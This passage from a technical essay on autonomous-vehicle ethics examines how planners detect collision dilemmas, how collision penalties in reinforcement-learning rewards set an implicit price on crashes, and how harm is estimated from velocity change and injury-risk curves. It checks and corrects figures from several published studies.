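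Bautin, Martinez and Fraichard use nearly the same formula in *Probabilistic Inevitable Collision States*, taking the minimum over complete trajectories. They equate the result with the probability that the state is an ICS, but the two can differ. If a pedestrian is equally likely to step left or right, and an AV can pass on either side, each choice has a 0.5 chance of hitting him, so the formula gives 0.5. Yet one side will be clear whichever way he steps, so the probability that no escape exists is zero. The relevant figure is 0.5 if the AV must choose a side before the pedestrian moves. If it can wait half a second to see which way he goes, it may not be in a dilemma.

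### Time to collision and real-time computing

Most warning and braking systems use a much simpler measure, time to collision (TTC), which is the time until two road users meet if both keep their present speed and direction. TTC doesn't show whether anyone can still prevent the collision. An AV that is 5 metres behind another car and closing at 5 m/s has a TTC of 1 second, but braking at 8 m/s² removes the difference in speed within about 1.6 metres. An AV driving at 100 km/h towards a wall 40 metres away has a longer TTC, about 1.4 seconds, but cannot stop in time. If it also has no room to steer around the wall, the collision is inevitable. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) reports that some researchers consider ICS a more robust criterion than TTC, partly for this reason, and describes using ICS to switch the vehicle to a mode that prepares for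 impact, usually by braking hard.

TTC takes very little time to compute, though. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) reports a calculation time of around a hundred-thousandth of a second for a car and an articulated lorry, including the lorry's trailer. Collision avoidance systems need a new result about every tenth of a second. A planner could therefore calculate TTC continuously and start the full search for a dilemma only when the value falls below a limit, as long as that limit is high enough to catch cases like the wall.

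Research from 2025 and 2026 provides parts of a real-time dilemma test, but not a complete one. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) represents each vehicle by two or three circles and estimates collision probabilities fast enough for motion planning. These probabilities would be the inputs for a threshold test. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) simulates pairs of road users on crossing paths, first with one accelerating and the other braking, then the reverse, to find the moment after which only one of them can still go first without a collision. A dilemma would begin when neither can, but the paper uses the method to evaluate prediction software, not to control a vehicle.

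*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into the path of driving models, comes closer to labelling dilemmas directly. It marks a collision as unavoidable if braking at a constant rate of up to 8 m/s² along the original path cannot prevent an at-fault collision with the inserted object within four seconds. At a look-ahead time of half a second, this applied to 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in the other, and at longer look-ahead times it applied to none. Steering might have prevented some of the collisions marked as unavoidable, since the criterion considers only braking.

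Limited computing power is still an obstacle to detecting dilemmas on the road. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) lists three unsolved problems of reachability methods: high memory use, long computing times in complex surroundings, and dependence on accurate predictions. *Dodging the Moose* (2026) tested emergency avoidance in a real electric vehicle when a stationary obstacle suddenly appeared. With limited time and memory, an onboard optimiser often can't reach a locally optimal solution, so the vehicle uses the best feasible one found before the cut-off, and its quality depends on the initial guess. When such a search finds no safe path, there may be none, or the computer may have run out of time. A dilemma detector would have to distinguish between these cases before handing the decision to the deliberation stage.

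## Collisions as negative rewards

Until the detector reports a dilemma, the reward determines what the AV does. De Moura and colleagues built theirs from two parts:

R = s_perf + s_conseq

The first part measures performance, meaning how well the AV is progressing on its journey. The second measures the action's consequences for compliance with traffic law and for other road users. If the AV collides with something, a fixed penalty replaces both.

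### The terms of the reward

Performance is a weighted sum of the AV's sideways distance from its planned path (q_lat), the angle between its heading and that path (Δθ), and its estimated time of arrival (q_eta).

s_perf = w_lat · q_lat + w_dir · Δθ + w_eta · q_eta

When the AV is standing still, a fixed penalty replaces this sum. The researchers chose the weights by rule of thumb so that the AV would reach its goal along the planned path if nobody else were on the road.

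The consequences are the sum of a traffic term, s_traf, and a proximity term, s_prox. Three offences add to the traffic term: exceeding the speed limit, driving in the opposite lane and driving on the pavement.

The proximity term depends on a safety zone around the AV. At the sides, the zone is a margin, and in front it is a margin plus the braking distance. The margins allow for how far other road users will move during the step. While the zone is clear, the AV can still avoid a collision by braking in a straight line. If the planner predicts that someone will be inside it, braking may no longer be enough, and the planner adds a cost:

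s_prox = c_st + w_v · (u_next − u_now)

Here c_st is a fixed negative reward for having someone in the zone, and w_v is a weight. The variable u is how fast the gap between the AV and the other road user is growing, so it is negative when they are getting closer.

Suppose c_st is −10, w_v is 2, and the AV is approaching a pedestrian at 4 m/s. If it slows by 0.5 m/s, u rises from −4 to −3.5 and the cost is −10 + 2 × 0.5 = −9. If it speeds up by 0.5 m/s, the cost is −11, and if it holds its speed, the cost is −10. An AV approaching at a steady 1 m/s would also get −10, because the formula measures only the change in closing speed. The AV's speed matters only because a higher speed lengthens the braking distance, and therefore the zone.

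The proximity cost is about ten times as large as the traffic costs. De Moura and colleagues call it "approximately 10 times lower", but the costs are negative, so this must mean further below zero, because they want to avoid trade-offs between traffic offences and possible collisions. With equal weights, the AV might pass dangerously close to a pedestrian to stay out of the opposite lane.

A ratio of ten makes such trade-offs rarer but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step for each offence and 10 for a pedestrian in the zone, and γ is 0.9. The AV can either commit two offences, speeding and driving in the opposite lane, for all four steps, or obey the law and have a pedestrian in its zone during the last step. The total penalty is 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 6.9 for the offences and 10 × 0.729 = 7.3 for the pedestrian, so the AV breaks the law and keeps its distance.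 With a fifth step, the penalty is 8.2 for the offences and 6.6 for the pedestrian, so the AV passes close to the pedestrian.

### One penalty for every collision

In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues write the original reward for a collision as a constant, c_col, which is the same whatever the AV hits. Neither they nor de Moura and colleagues give its value. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), choosing such values by hand is normal in reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy, usually in a simulator, from the rewards that follow its actions. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025), which trains a car to keep clear of the vehicles ahead and behind, also replaces its other reward terms with a constant after a crash, and suggests a value like −3,000.

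The penalty is needed even though the planner also removes colliding actions when it fixes the policy, because removal only affects the state in which the AV would choose the action. The penalty lowers the value of a state in which a collision is unavoidable, and the Bellman equation passes this low value back to earlier states, so the AV can turn away in time. The penalty also covers actions whose intended path is clear but which may still end in a collision, with a probability of 0.1, through an error in execution. Removing every such action would leave the AV with few options, so the penalty instead lowers the value of each one in proportion to its risk.

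### What a finite penalty permits

Any finite penalty sets a price at which the planner will risk a collision. Let C be the size of the penalty, so that c_col = −C. Suppose a risky action is better than the safe alternative by a gain g, such as time saved, and causes a collision with probability p. If the AV keeps the gain even when it crashes, the risky action is better on average by g − pC, and the planner chooses it when

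g > p · C

In the AVEthics reward, the penalty replaces the gain, so the exact condition is (1 − p) · g > p · C. For small probabilities, the two conditions are almost the same. With a gain of 2 points and a penalty of 1,000, the planner accepts any risk below about 1 in 500. Lowering that threshold to 1 in a million would require a penalty of 2 million.

Discounting reduces the penalty for later collisions. With γ at 0.9, a collision four steps (two seconds) ahead carries 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the full penalty C. If C is 1,000, a 1% risk of that collision lowers the expected reward by 6.6 points, compared with 10 for the same risk of an immediate collision. An immediate gain of 8 points would therefore outweigh the later risk but not the immediate one.

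The planner does not penalise a collision beyond its decision horizon. In one of the runs by de Moura and colleagues, a pedestrian crossed the road at an angle while the oncoming car started 40 metres down the road. With a four-step horizon, the planner did not detect the collision, so it avoided only the smaller penalty for driving on the pavement, and the AV crashed. With a five-step horizon, the AV accelerated, mounted the pavement and avoided the accident.

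In the 2020 companion paper, Evans and colleagues hold that the priority of avoiding harm over obeying traffic law must not depend on the discount factor. A large enough collision penalty, C, could achieve this for collisions that are certain. Suppose a plan has four steps, the discount factor is 0.9, and every collision-free step has a reward between −20 and 0. The worst collision-free plan totals −20 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −69. A plan that is perfect until it ends in a crash in the fourth step totals −0.729 × C, so the collision-free plan scores higher if C is more than about 94. If the crash has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the penalty has to be ten times larger, and no finite penalty is large enough for every probability.

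The designers could also stop discounting the penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to recorded driving, scores the AV's path in 3.2-second stretches. Any stretch with a collision gets −5, whether the crash comes at the beginning or the end.

### Why the penalty cannot settle a dilemma

If every action leads to a certain and immediate collision, every total includes the same penalty. Let x_a stand for everything else the planner counts for action a, and x_b for the same in action b. The difference between the two totals is

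(x_a − C) − (x_b − C) = x_a − x_b

C cancels out, whether it is 100 or 100 million. In the earlier example of braking and steering, the AV braked because the remaining terms favoured braking by 3 points. In the AVEthics reward, the penalty replaces the other terms, so all the actions tie and the choice could depend on the order in which the program lists them.

The reward in *Beyond Policy Support* produces the same tie, because it also gives −5 for leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre. If an AV can avoid a pedestrian only by going that far off the road, hitting her and avoiding her get the same score. If there is nothing to hit beside the road, this isn't even a dilemma under de Moura's definition.

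When the collisions differ in probability or timing, C doesn't cancel, but it favours an action for the wrong reasons. If one action is certain to hit a barrier and another has a 0.9 chance of hitting a cyclist, their expected penalties are C and 0.9 × C, so a large C sends the AV towards the cyclist. With γ at 0.9, delaying a certain collision by one step also reduces the penalty by a tenth, even if the later collision does more harm. Evans and colleagues conclude that performance and proximity make no sense as criteria once every action leads to a collision.

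### Different weights for different road users

The weights that the 2023 chapter adds to the reward for ordinary driving apply to both the proximity cost and the collision penalty. With a weight w_i for each road user i, the formulas become:

s_conseq = s_traf + Σ w_i · s_prox,i

R = w_i · c_col, if the AV collides with road user i

The weight measures how strong that person's claim to safety is relative to that of the AV's passengers. It stays constant during the drive and depends only on the valence, the Ethical Valence Theory's measure of social acceptability.

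With these weights, the planner takes a risk when g > p · w_i · C. It accepts half the usual probability of a collision for someone with a weight of 2, and twice the usual probability for someone with a weight of 0.5. If a weight were very low, keeping a distance from that person would no longer take priority over traffic law. For example, if the penalty for having someone in the zone is normally ten times the penalty for an offence, a weight of 0.1 makes the two equal, and the AV would pass close to that person as readily as it would cross into the opposite lane. So the weights need a lower limit, which the chapter doesn't set.

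The chapter suggests using machine learning to fit the reward's many parameters to recorded driving. Designers would first use selected dilemma situations to fit the function that turns valences into weights. They would then alternate between fitting the other parameters and refitting this function, so that fitting the ordinary terms doesn't cancel out the ethical constraints.

Weighted penalties can break a tie between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a car. But they don't depend on impact speed, so touching a pedestrian at walking pace receives the same penalty as hitting him at 50 km/h. The formula also has only one weight per collision, so it doesn't specify the penalty for hitting two people at once.

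Other recent rewards have similar features. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets the reward at −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving the road also costs 15, however, so the AV gains nothing by driving off an empty road to spare a cyclist. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) makes the penalty for hitting another vehicle grow with speed:

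R = −C · (1 + 0.1v)

The penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is twice the penalty for one at almost zero speed. The researchers draw C at random between 0 and 1 to simulate a varied set of drivers, so some drivers receive almost no penalty for a crash.

### The crash rates that published rewards accept

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tested whether published reward functions favour safe driving. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for AVs and chose ten for close study, asking their authors for missing details. For each reward function, they estimated the total undiscounted reward in three cases: a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten functions allowed this comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

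One of the seven reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This function gives the AV 1 point for every metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for the greatest possible collision damage. An AV that crashes after 500 metres therefore scores about 500, while one that stays parked scores 0.

The other two rewards ranked parking above the crash, so Knox and colleagues worked out how often a vehicle could crash before parking became the better choice. One of these rewards, for crossing a junction, gives +1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass.

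| Case | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Parked until time runs out after 20 seconds | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |
| Successful crossing in 4 seconds | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway, after 2 seconds | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

If q is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

0.8 · q − 10.1 · (1 − q) = −1

This gives q = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this reward permits a crash every 0.11 km, while the other permits one every 1.02 km. Even the lower rate is about 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, according to a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues.

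The totals depend on assumptions about speed and distance, and one of the seven rewards was for a racing video game. A bad reward also doesn't always produce bad driving. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal adds 1 point, a collision subtracts 0.75, and the simulated car can carry on afterwards. A car that hits something once and then arrives scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would get for staying parked. But a drive without collisions scores 1, so avoiding the collision is still best when the car can do it. The low penalty causes trouble when the car might crash on the way. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), arriving adds 100 points and a collision subtracts 50. On these two terms alone, a trip with a 60% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10.

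Knox and colleagues also criticise rewards that measure how designers think a car should drive instead of what the drive achieves. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The AVEthics proximity cost is open to the same criticism, although a planner that looks only two seconds ahead needs some warning of later collisions.

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the driving was satisfactory. De Moura and colleagues also chose their weights for one scene, and their AV still made small, pointless changes of direction.

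Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money instead. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone costs about 1.2 cents, and the AV would take the risk for any benefit worth more. Trading risk for money this way sounds callous, but designers who choose a penalty of 1,000 points have also set a price on a collision, and they may not know what it is.

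### When the penalty is too large

A very high collision penalty can teach a vehicle not to move. A program that has just started learning crashes often, so staying still gives it the best results so far, but it can't learn to drive that way. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't measure how common it is. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

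Large penalties also make learning unstable, according to *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016). If accidents have probability p and the penalty is r, r has to be much larger than 1/p, or the program may learn to overtake recklessly. But the variance of the total reward grows with p · r². For example, if p is one in a million and r is 10 million, accidents reduce the reward by an average of 10 points per drive, with a variance of about 100 million. Estimating this average with a standard error of 1 point would take about 100 million trial drives. The paper concludes that the whole system has to be designed differently to solve this problem.

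The AVEthics planner doesn't have this problem, because it calculates averages from probabilities that its designers supply. But it can still leave the AV stuck. Suppose every way past a parked van in a narrow street carries the assumed 0.1 chance of slipping into the van. With a penalty of 1,000, passing the van loses about 100 points on average. If standing still loses 5 points per step, waiting for four steps loses about 17, so the AV waits every time it plans. Lowering the penalty would get it moving, but would also make it take more risks around people. A better estimate of the chance of slipping would solve the problem without that side effect.

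Learning systems can also rely less on the collision penalty. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards that give more frequent guidance, such as a small bonus for every step without a collision or a penalty when the time to collision is short. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its AV learned to drive safely even with a collision penalty of zero, as long as it received no reward after a collision. After a crash, the AV therefore loses all the reward it would have received on the rest of the drive. This works because its ordinary rewards are never negative. If every second of driving had a negative reward, the AV could increase its total by crashing early.

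### Constraints, priorities and sufficient weights

Designers can also forbid collisions instead of penalising them. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) compares the two approaches. One program learned with a penalty of 1 to 5 points for a collision and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The other could choose only from a list of acceptable actions, so it never incurred the collision penalty. Working out which actions are acceptable takes more computation as the number of states grows.

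Constraints can apply at other levels too. De Moura and colleagues cite work by Thornton and others on an overtaking controller that expresses steering limits, traffic rules and smooth driving partly as duties and partly as consequences to be weighed. Svegliato and colleagues treat moral principles as constraints on the whole policy.

In a dilemma, a hard constraint against collisions leaves the planner with no permitted action, so the AVEthics design needs a deliberation stage.

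A planner can still choose between actions by using a strict priority order. It compares them on the most important rule first and looks at the next rule only if there is a tie. Rulebooks for AVs rank driving rules this way, and Goodall's preference for property damage over injury, and injury over death, is a simple example. Under such an order, no amount of lost time can outweigh a collision. But exact ties are rare when the planner compares probabilities. An AV that put collision risk first would take a ten-minute detour to reduce the risk from 1.1 to 1.0 in a million, and would rank staying parked above setting out. Designers can treat nearly equal risks as ties, but then they have to decide how much extra risk a shorter journey is worth, which is the kind of trade-off the order was meant to avoid.

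Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep a single reward and calculate how much weight its ethical part needs for the best policy to be ethical. The earlier calculation, which found that a penalty of just over 94 was enough, is a simple version of this. Calculating the weight replaces trial and error and avoids making the penalty larger than necessary. But the result holds only for the rewards and probabilities in the model. In the same example, a penalty of 950 stops the AV from taking a 1 in 10 risk of a crash, but it might still take a 1 in 100 risk. If every policy leads to a collision, no weight can make the planner avoid one, so the designers still need a way to compare collisions.

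## Measuring harm in a collision

The AVEthics planner compares collisions by giving each road user a number for harm. The number doesn't stand for any particular injury. It is the change in the road user's velocity during the crash, multiplied by a constant for physical vulnerability:

h_k = c_k · |v_f − v_k|

Here v_k is the velocity of road user k just before the impact, v_f is the velocity just after it, and c_k is the vulnerability constant. Velocity includes direction, so a car that goes from 14 m/s to a stop has the same velocity change as one that goes from 4 m/s forwards to 10 m/s backwards.

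### From momentum to harm

To find v_f, de Moura and colleagues treat the two vehicles as points that move on together after the crash. Their total momentum stays the same:

m_k · v_k + m_l · v_l = (m_k + m_l) · v_f

Solving for v_f and subtracting v_k gives the velocity change of vehicle k:

|v_f − v_k| = m_l / (m_k + m_l) · Δv

Δv is the difference in velocity between the two road users just before they collide. The lighter vehicle's velocity changes by a larger share of Δv, so its occupants suffer more harm.

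The planner uses simplified models for two kinds of crash. In the first, the AV hits a pedestrian and keeps its speed because it is much heavier, while the pedestrian takes on the AV's velocity. The harm to the AV's occupants is therefore zero. In the second, the AV hits a wall, v_f is zero, and only the AV's occupants suffer harm.

An action can have several outcomes, so the planner averages the harm over them by probability. This is the expected harm to road user k from action a in state s:

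h_exp,k(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h_k(s, a, s′)

### Three ways to crash at 15 m/s

Evans and colleagues apply the formulas to their scene with a car to the left, a pedestrian ahead and a wall to the right. In their situation 1, the AV is carrying three people at 15 m/s, and the car is an oncoming Citroën carrying two. Δv is 23.1 m/s for the car, 14.1 m/s for the pedestrian and 14.2 m/s for the wall.

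The paper doesn't give the masses, but those used by de Moura and colleagues fit its results. With 80 kg per person, the AV weighs 2,345 kg and the Citroën 1,225 kg. The AV's velocity change is then 1,225 / 3,570 × 23.1 = 7.9 m/s, and the Citroën's is 15.2 m/s. The published harms are 8.77 for the AV's occupants and 16.80 for the Citroën's, both about 1.11 times the velocity change. The harm to the pedestrian is 15.7 if the AV hits them, and the harm to the AV's occupants is 15.80 if it hits the wall.

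Because the planner allows for steering errors, as usual, each choice has some chance of leading to the outcome of a neighbouring one. If the AV goes straight on, its occupants have an expected harm of 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46. Each swerve is at the end of the range, so it should succeed with probability 0.9. The Citroën's expected harm is calculated this way, as 0.9 × 16.80 = 15.12. The AV's figures use 0.8 instead, which leaves a tenth of the probability unaccounted for. They give an expected harm of 0.8 × 8.77 = 7.02 for hitting the Citroën and 0.8 × 15.80 = 12.64 for hitting the wall.

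| Intended collision | AV's occupants, as published | AV's occupants, with 0.9 | Citroën's occupants | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citroën | 7.02 | 7.89 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| Pedestrian | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Wall | 12.64 | 14.22 | 0 | 1.57 |

The correction raises the expected harm to the AV's occupants by an eighth for both swerves and doesn't change it for the pedestrian collision. The pedestrian collision already had the lowest value, so the ranking stays the same. The same error occurs in situation 2, where the AV travels at 7.5 m/s. Correcting it raises the AV's expected harm from 4.08 to 4.59 for the Citroën and from 4.86 to 5.46 for the wall. The value for the pedestrian is 1.12, so the ranking again stays the same.

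The assumption that the wall stops the AV completely (v_f = 0) could matter more. With the steering rates and wheelbase in de Moura's simulation, an AV at this speed can turn only about 25 degrees in the half second before the crash. If the wall runs along the road, as the barriers do in that simulation, the AV would hit it at a shallow angle and might lose only the part of its velocity directed into the wall, about 6 m/s. The harm to its occupants would then be smaller than in the crash with the Citroën, whereas in the paper it is almost twice as large.

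### Thresholds for serious injury

The planner also needs a criterion for when a crash is severe. Evans and colleagues use MAIS3+, a standard category of serious injury in which a person has at least one injury graded 3 or higher on the 0-to-6 Abbreviated Injury Scale. They typically call a crash severe when the probability of such an injury reaches 10%, and take the corresponding speeds from crash research.

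| Collision | Threshold (m/s) | Threshold (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6.94 | 25 |
| Vehicle, frontal | 7.78 | 28 |
| Vehicle, rear | 10.56 | 38 |
| Vehicle, near side (the driver's) | 5.56 | 20 |
| Vehicle, far side | 6.39 | 23 |

The vehicle thresholds come from *Exploration of vehicle impact speed* (Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues, 2016). A companion paper by the same team, *Proposed vehicle impact speed* (2015), defines "delta-v" as the change in one vehicle's velocity during the crash. Evans and colleagues instead compare the thresholds with the difference in velocity between the two vehicles, which is always larger when both can move.

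In situation 1 this makes no difference, because the AV's own velocity changes by 7.9 m/s, just above the frontal threshold of 7.78 m/s. In situation 2, the paper uses a Δv of 14.87 m/s for the crash with the Citroën and so counts it as severe. But the AV's own velocity changes by only 5.1 m/s, well under the threshold, while the Citroën's changes by 9.8 m/s, so the crash is severe only for the people in the Citroën. With this corrected, the AV would hit the Citroën instead of the wall under one of the paper's two moral profiles, since both choices spare the pedestrian equally and hitting the Citroën harms the AV's passengers less.

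The pedestrian threshold comes from Kröyer's *Is 30 km/h a 'safe' speed?* (2015), which relates injuries in Sweden to the mean travel speed measured at accident sites. Drivers usually brake before they hit someone, so the impact speed is usually lower than the mean travel speed. A planner that treats 25 km/h as an impact speed will probably underestimate the injury. Kröyer's definition of severe injury is also stricter than MAIS3+, because a single grade 3 injury doesn't meet it.

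### The vulnerability constant

Evans and colleagues define the constant by the probability of serious injury at a given Δv:

c = 1 / (1 − Prob_MAIS3+(Δv))

They don't publish the values they used, but dividing each harm by the velocity change recovers them.

| Who suffers the harm | Velocity change → harm, situation 1 | Constant | Velocity change → harm, situation 2 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
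| AV's occupants, hitting the Citroën | 7.9 → 8.77 | 1.11 | 5.1 → 5.10 | 1.00 |
| AV's occupants, hitting the wall | 14.2 → 15.80 | 1.11 | 6.07 → 6.07 | 1.00 |
| Citroën's occupants | 15.2 → 16.80 | 1.11 | 9.8 → 10.85 | 1.11 |
| Pedestrian | 14.1 → 15.7 | 1.11 | 5.63 → 5.63 | 1.00 |

The constant is 1.11 where a road user's own velocity change exceeds the threshold and 1.00 everywhere else. Since 1 / (1 − 0.1) = 1.11, the program seems to have used a probability of 10% for every crash above the threshold, however fast, and zero for every crash below it. De Moura and colleagues had set the constant to 1 because the speeds in their simulation were too low to register on the fatality curves they used.

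The vulnerability constant barely reflects how vulnerable a person is. A pedestrian struck at 14.1 m/s gets a harm of 15.7, and a car passenger who hits a wall at 14.2 m/s gets 15.80. If the steering never slipped and the planner added up everyone's harm, it would rate running over the pedestrian as the least harmful choice, a tenth of a point below hitting the wall.

Crash research suggests the opposite. The car-safety supplier Autoliv, summarising its own published study, puts the speed limit for a 10% risk of serious injury at 25 km/h where cars meet pedestrians and 55 km/h for cars in head-on impacts. When two equally heavy cars meet head-on at the same speed, each loses all its speed, much as it would against a wall. On these figures, car occupants can take about twice the velocity change that a pedestrian can.

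The formula would separate the two better if the program used real probabilities. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, which uses American data, puts the risk of an injury of grade 4 or higher at 10% at 7.6 m/s, 50% at 14.8 m/s and 90% at 21.5 m/s. Interpolating between these points gives about 45% at 14.1 m/s. The constant would then be about 1.8 and the pedestrian's harm about 26, and both would be higher still for injuries of grade 3 and up. The wall figure would barely change if Autoliv's estimate is right, but it would also rise if the lower threshold from Jurewicz and colleagues is right.

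Real probabilities would create a new difficulty, though, because the constant grows without limit as the risk approaches certainty. It is 2 at a risk of 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. On the American curve, a pedestrian hit at 14.8 m/s would have a harm of about 30 and one hit at 21.5 m/s about 215, so a 45% increase in speed would produce about seven times the harm. Small errors in the injury curve would then determine the result at high speeds, where Jurewicz and colleagues call their own curves unreliable because the crash data contain few cases.

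### Who and what the figures leave out

The data behind the vehicle thresholds cover belted people aged 16 to 55 in the front seats, in American crashes without a rollover. They exclude children, pensioners and anyone in the back of a robotaxi. Jurewicz and colleagues also found that studies with similar methods and sources gave different curves. They suggest a limit of 30 km/h for head-on crashes, compared with Autoliv's 55 km/h. Evans and colleagues list further weaknesses of such data: they come from a few countries, minor crashes often go unreported, and investigators have to estimate the impact speeds afterwards.

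Age matters for pedestrians too. A 70-year-old hit at a given speed has a similar risk of death to a 30-year-old hit at a higher speed. A planner could include age in the harm estimate, but it would have to recognise age from its sensors, and its designers would have to be sure they were using age to predict injury, not to rank people.

Posture and the structure of the other vehicle also affect injury, and Evans and colleagues accept that the AV won't have information about either. Its own shape, however, is known. SUVs protect their occupants but are more dangerous to everyone else, and the height of the bonnet's front edge determines which part of a pedestrian's body it strikes. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2026) estimates the effects of impact speed and front-end height together from 202 crashes. A manufacturer could use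 such a curve for each model it sells. The harm formula has no separate term for shape, so the constant would have to account for it.

The number of people in a vehicle affects harm only through their weight, and adding people lowers the harm figure when it should raise it. A fuller AV is heavier, so its velocity changes less in a collision. In situation 1, an AV with one person on board would have a harm of 9.2 from hitting the Citroën. With five on board, the velocity change drops to 7.6 m/s, just under the threshold, and the harm falls to 7.6. Anyone who used the harm figures alone would conclude that it is better to crash with a full car, although the design does account for the number of people separately, when it ranks road users.

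Setting harm to the AV's occupants at zero in pedestrian collisions is a fair approximation for the impact itself, since the momentum formula gives the AV a velocity change of about 0.5 m/s when it hits an 80 kg pedestrian. But with this setting, a planner designed to protect its own passengers will always rank hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting anything solid. The zero also ignores later events, such as the AV then hitting something else.

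Harm estimates are least certain for walls and posts. Evans and colleagues apply the vehicle threshold to them, but Jurewicz and colleagues found no simple curve for crashes with narrow roadside objects and safety barriers. They warn that velocity change predicts injury poorly in these crashes, where the area of impact and the rigidity of the object also matter.

### Other ways to predict injury

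Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, measure harm differently for people inside and outside the AV. For pedestrians they use impact speed. For occupants they estimate how far the front of the car crumples, treating it as a spring:

x = v · √(m / k)

Here v is the impact speed, m is the mass of the car with its occupants, and k is the stiffness, 894 kN/m for a Toyota Yaris. At 15.6 m/s the formula gives 0.58 metres, close to the 0.56 metres in a detailed crash simulation. The crumple zone is 0.59 metres long, and beyond that the cabin starts to deform. Pickering and Burnham then place both measures on five levels of severity with penalties of 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400, interpolate between the levels, and multiply the result by the number of people.

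In their example, an AV with two occupants is travelling at 20 m/s and can hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians 10 metres ahead. Braking reduces the impact speed to 17.3 m/s. By their formulas, hitting the barrier crushes the car by 0.69 metres and gives a harm value of about 420 per occupant, or 835 in total. Hitting the pedestrians gives about 240 each, or 475 in total. An AV that minimises total harm would therefore steer into the pedestrians. With only one occupant, the harm from hitting the barrier would be about 350, and the AV would stay on course towards it.

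This model counts people, but its scale repeats the problem in the AVEthics constant. The middle level pairs a pedestrian hit at about 15.6 m/s with almost exactly the crumpling of a Yaris that hits a barrier at that speed. American crash tests use this speed, and the damage stays within the crumple zone. On the American pedestrian curve, more than half of pedestrians struck at that speed would have an injury of grade 4 or higher. The pairing determines how the model weighs harm to occupants against harm to pedestrians, and the AV's choice in the example depends on that weighting.

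Recent work for planners mostly measures severity without predicting injury. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* uses kinetic energy, weighted by which parts of the vehicles touch. It adds the squares of the two speeds for a head-on crash and subtracts them for a rear-end crash. But the energy a crash absorbs depends on the square of the closing speed. Before weighting, a car at 30 m/s that runs into the back of one at 25 m/s scores 900 − 625 = 275, while a head-on crash between two cars at 10 m/s scores 200. The squares of the closing speeds are 25 and 400. A head-on weight 1.4 times the rear-end weight would put the two crashes in the right order, but matching the ratio of 25 to 400 would take a weight 22 times the rear-end one. The method also gives one value for the whole crash, so it can't show who gets hurt.

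*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, addresses that last point by calculating risk separately for each road user. For example, a car that drives into another's door does more harm to the people behind the door than to its own occupants. In simulations, balancing everyone's risk raised the AV's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3%. Those figures also reflect how well each road user can see the others coming, so they don't isolate the effect of measuring injury properly.

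The closest to an injury model is the one in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. It derives each party's velocity change from the same momentum formula as AVEthics, written u here, and converts it with a logistic curve:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·u − c_a))

The three constants come from earlier empirical work. Harm rises steeply in the middle range of speeds and levels off once serious injury is almost certain. It stays between 0 and 1, so it avoids the excessively large values of the AVEthics constant. The planner multiplies harm by the probability of the collision and takes the highest result along the path.

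Evans and colleagues would also have preferred a logistic curve, but they used a straight line because open crash databases didn't record velocities at impact. In *Impact speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes*, Doecke, Baldock and colleagues (2020) instead took impact speeds from the event data recorders in crashed cars and produced a separate curve for each type of impact.

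## The deliberation stage and three rules for choosing

Expected harm does not affect ordinary driving. The AVEthics algorithm uses it only when the planner has computed the values of all the states and is turning them into a policy.

### Where the algorithm branches

The 2020 planner by de Moura and colleagues and the 2023 version by Evans and colleagues both choose the action with the best value in ordinary states and switch to a rule based on expected harm in dilemma states.

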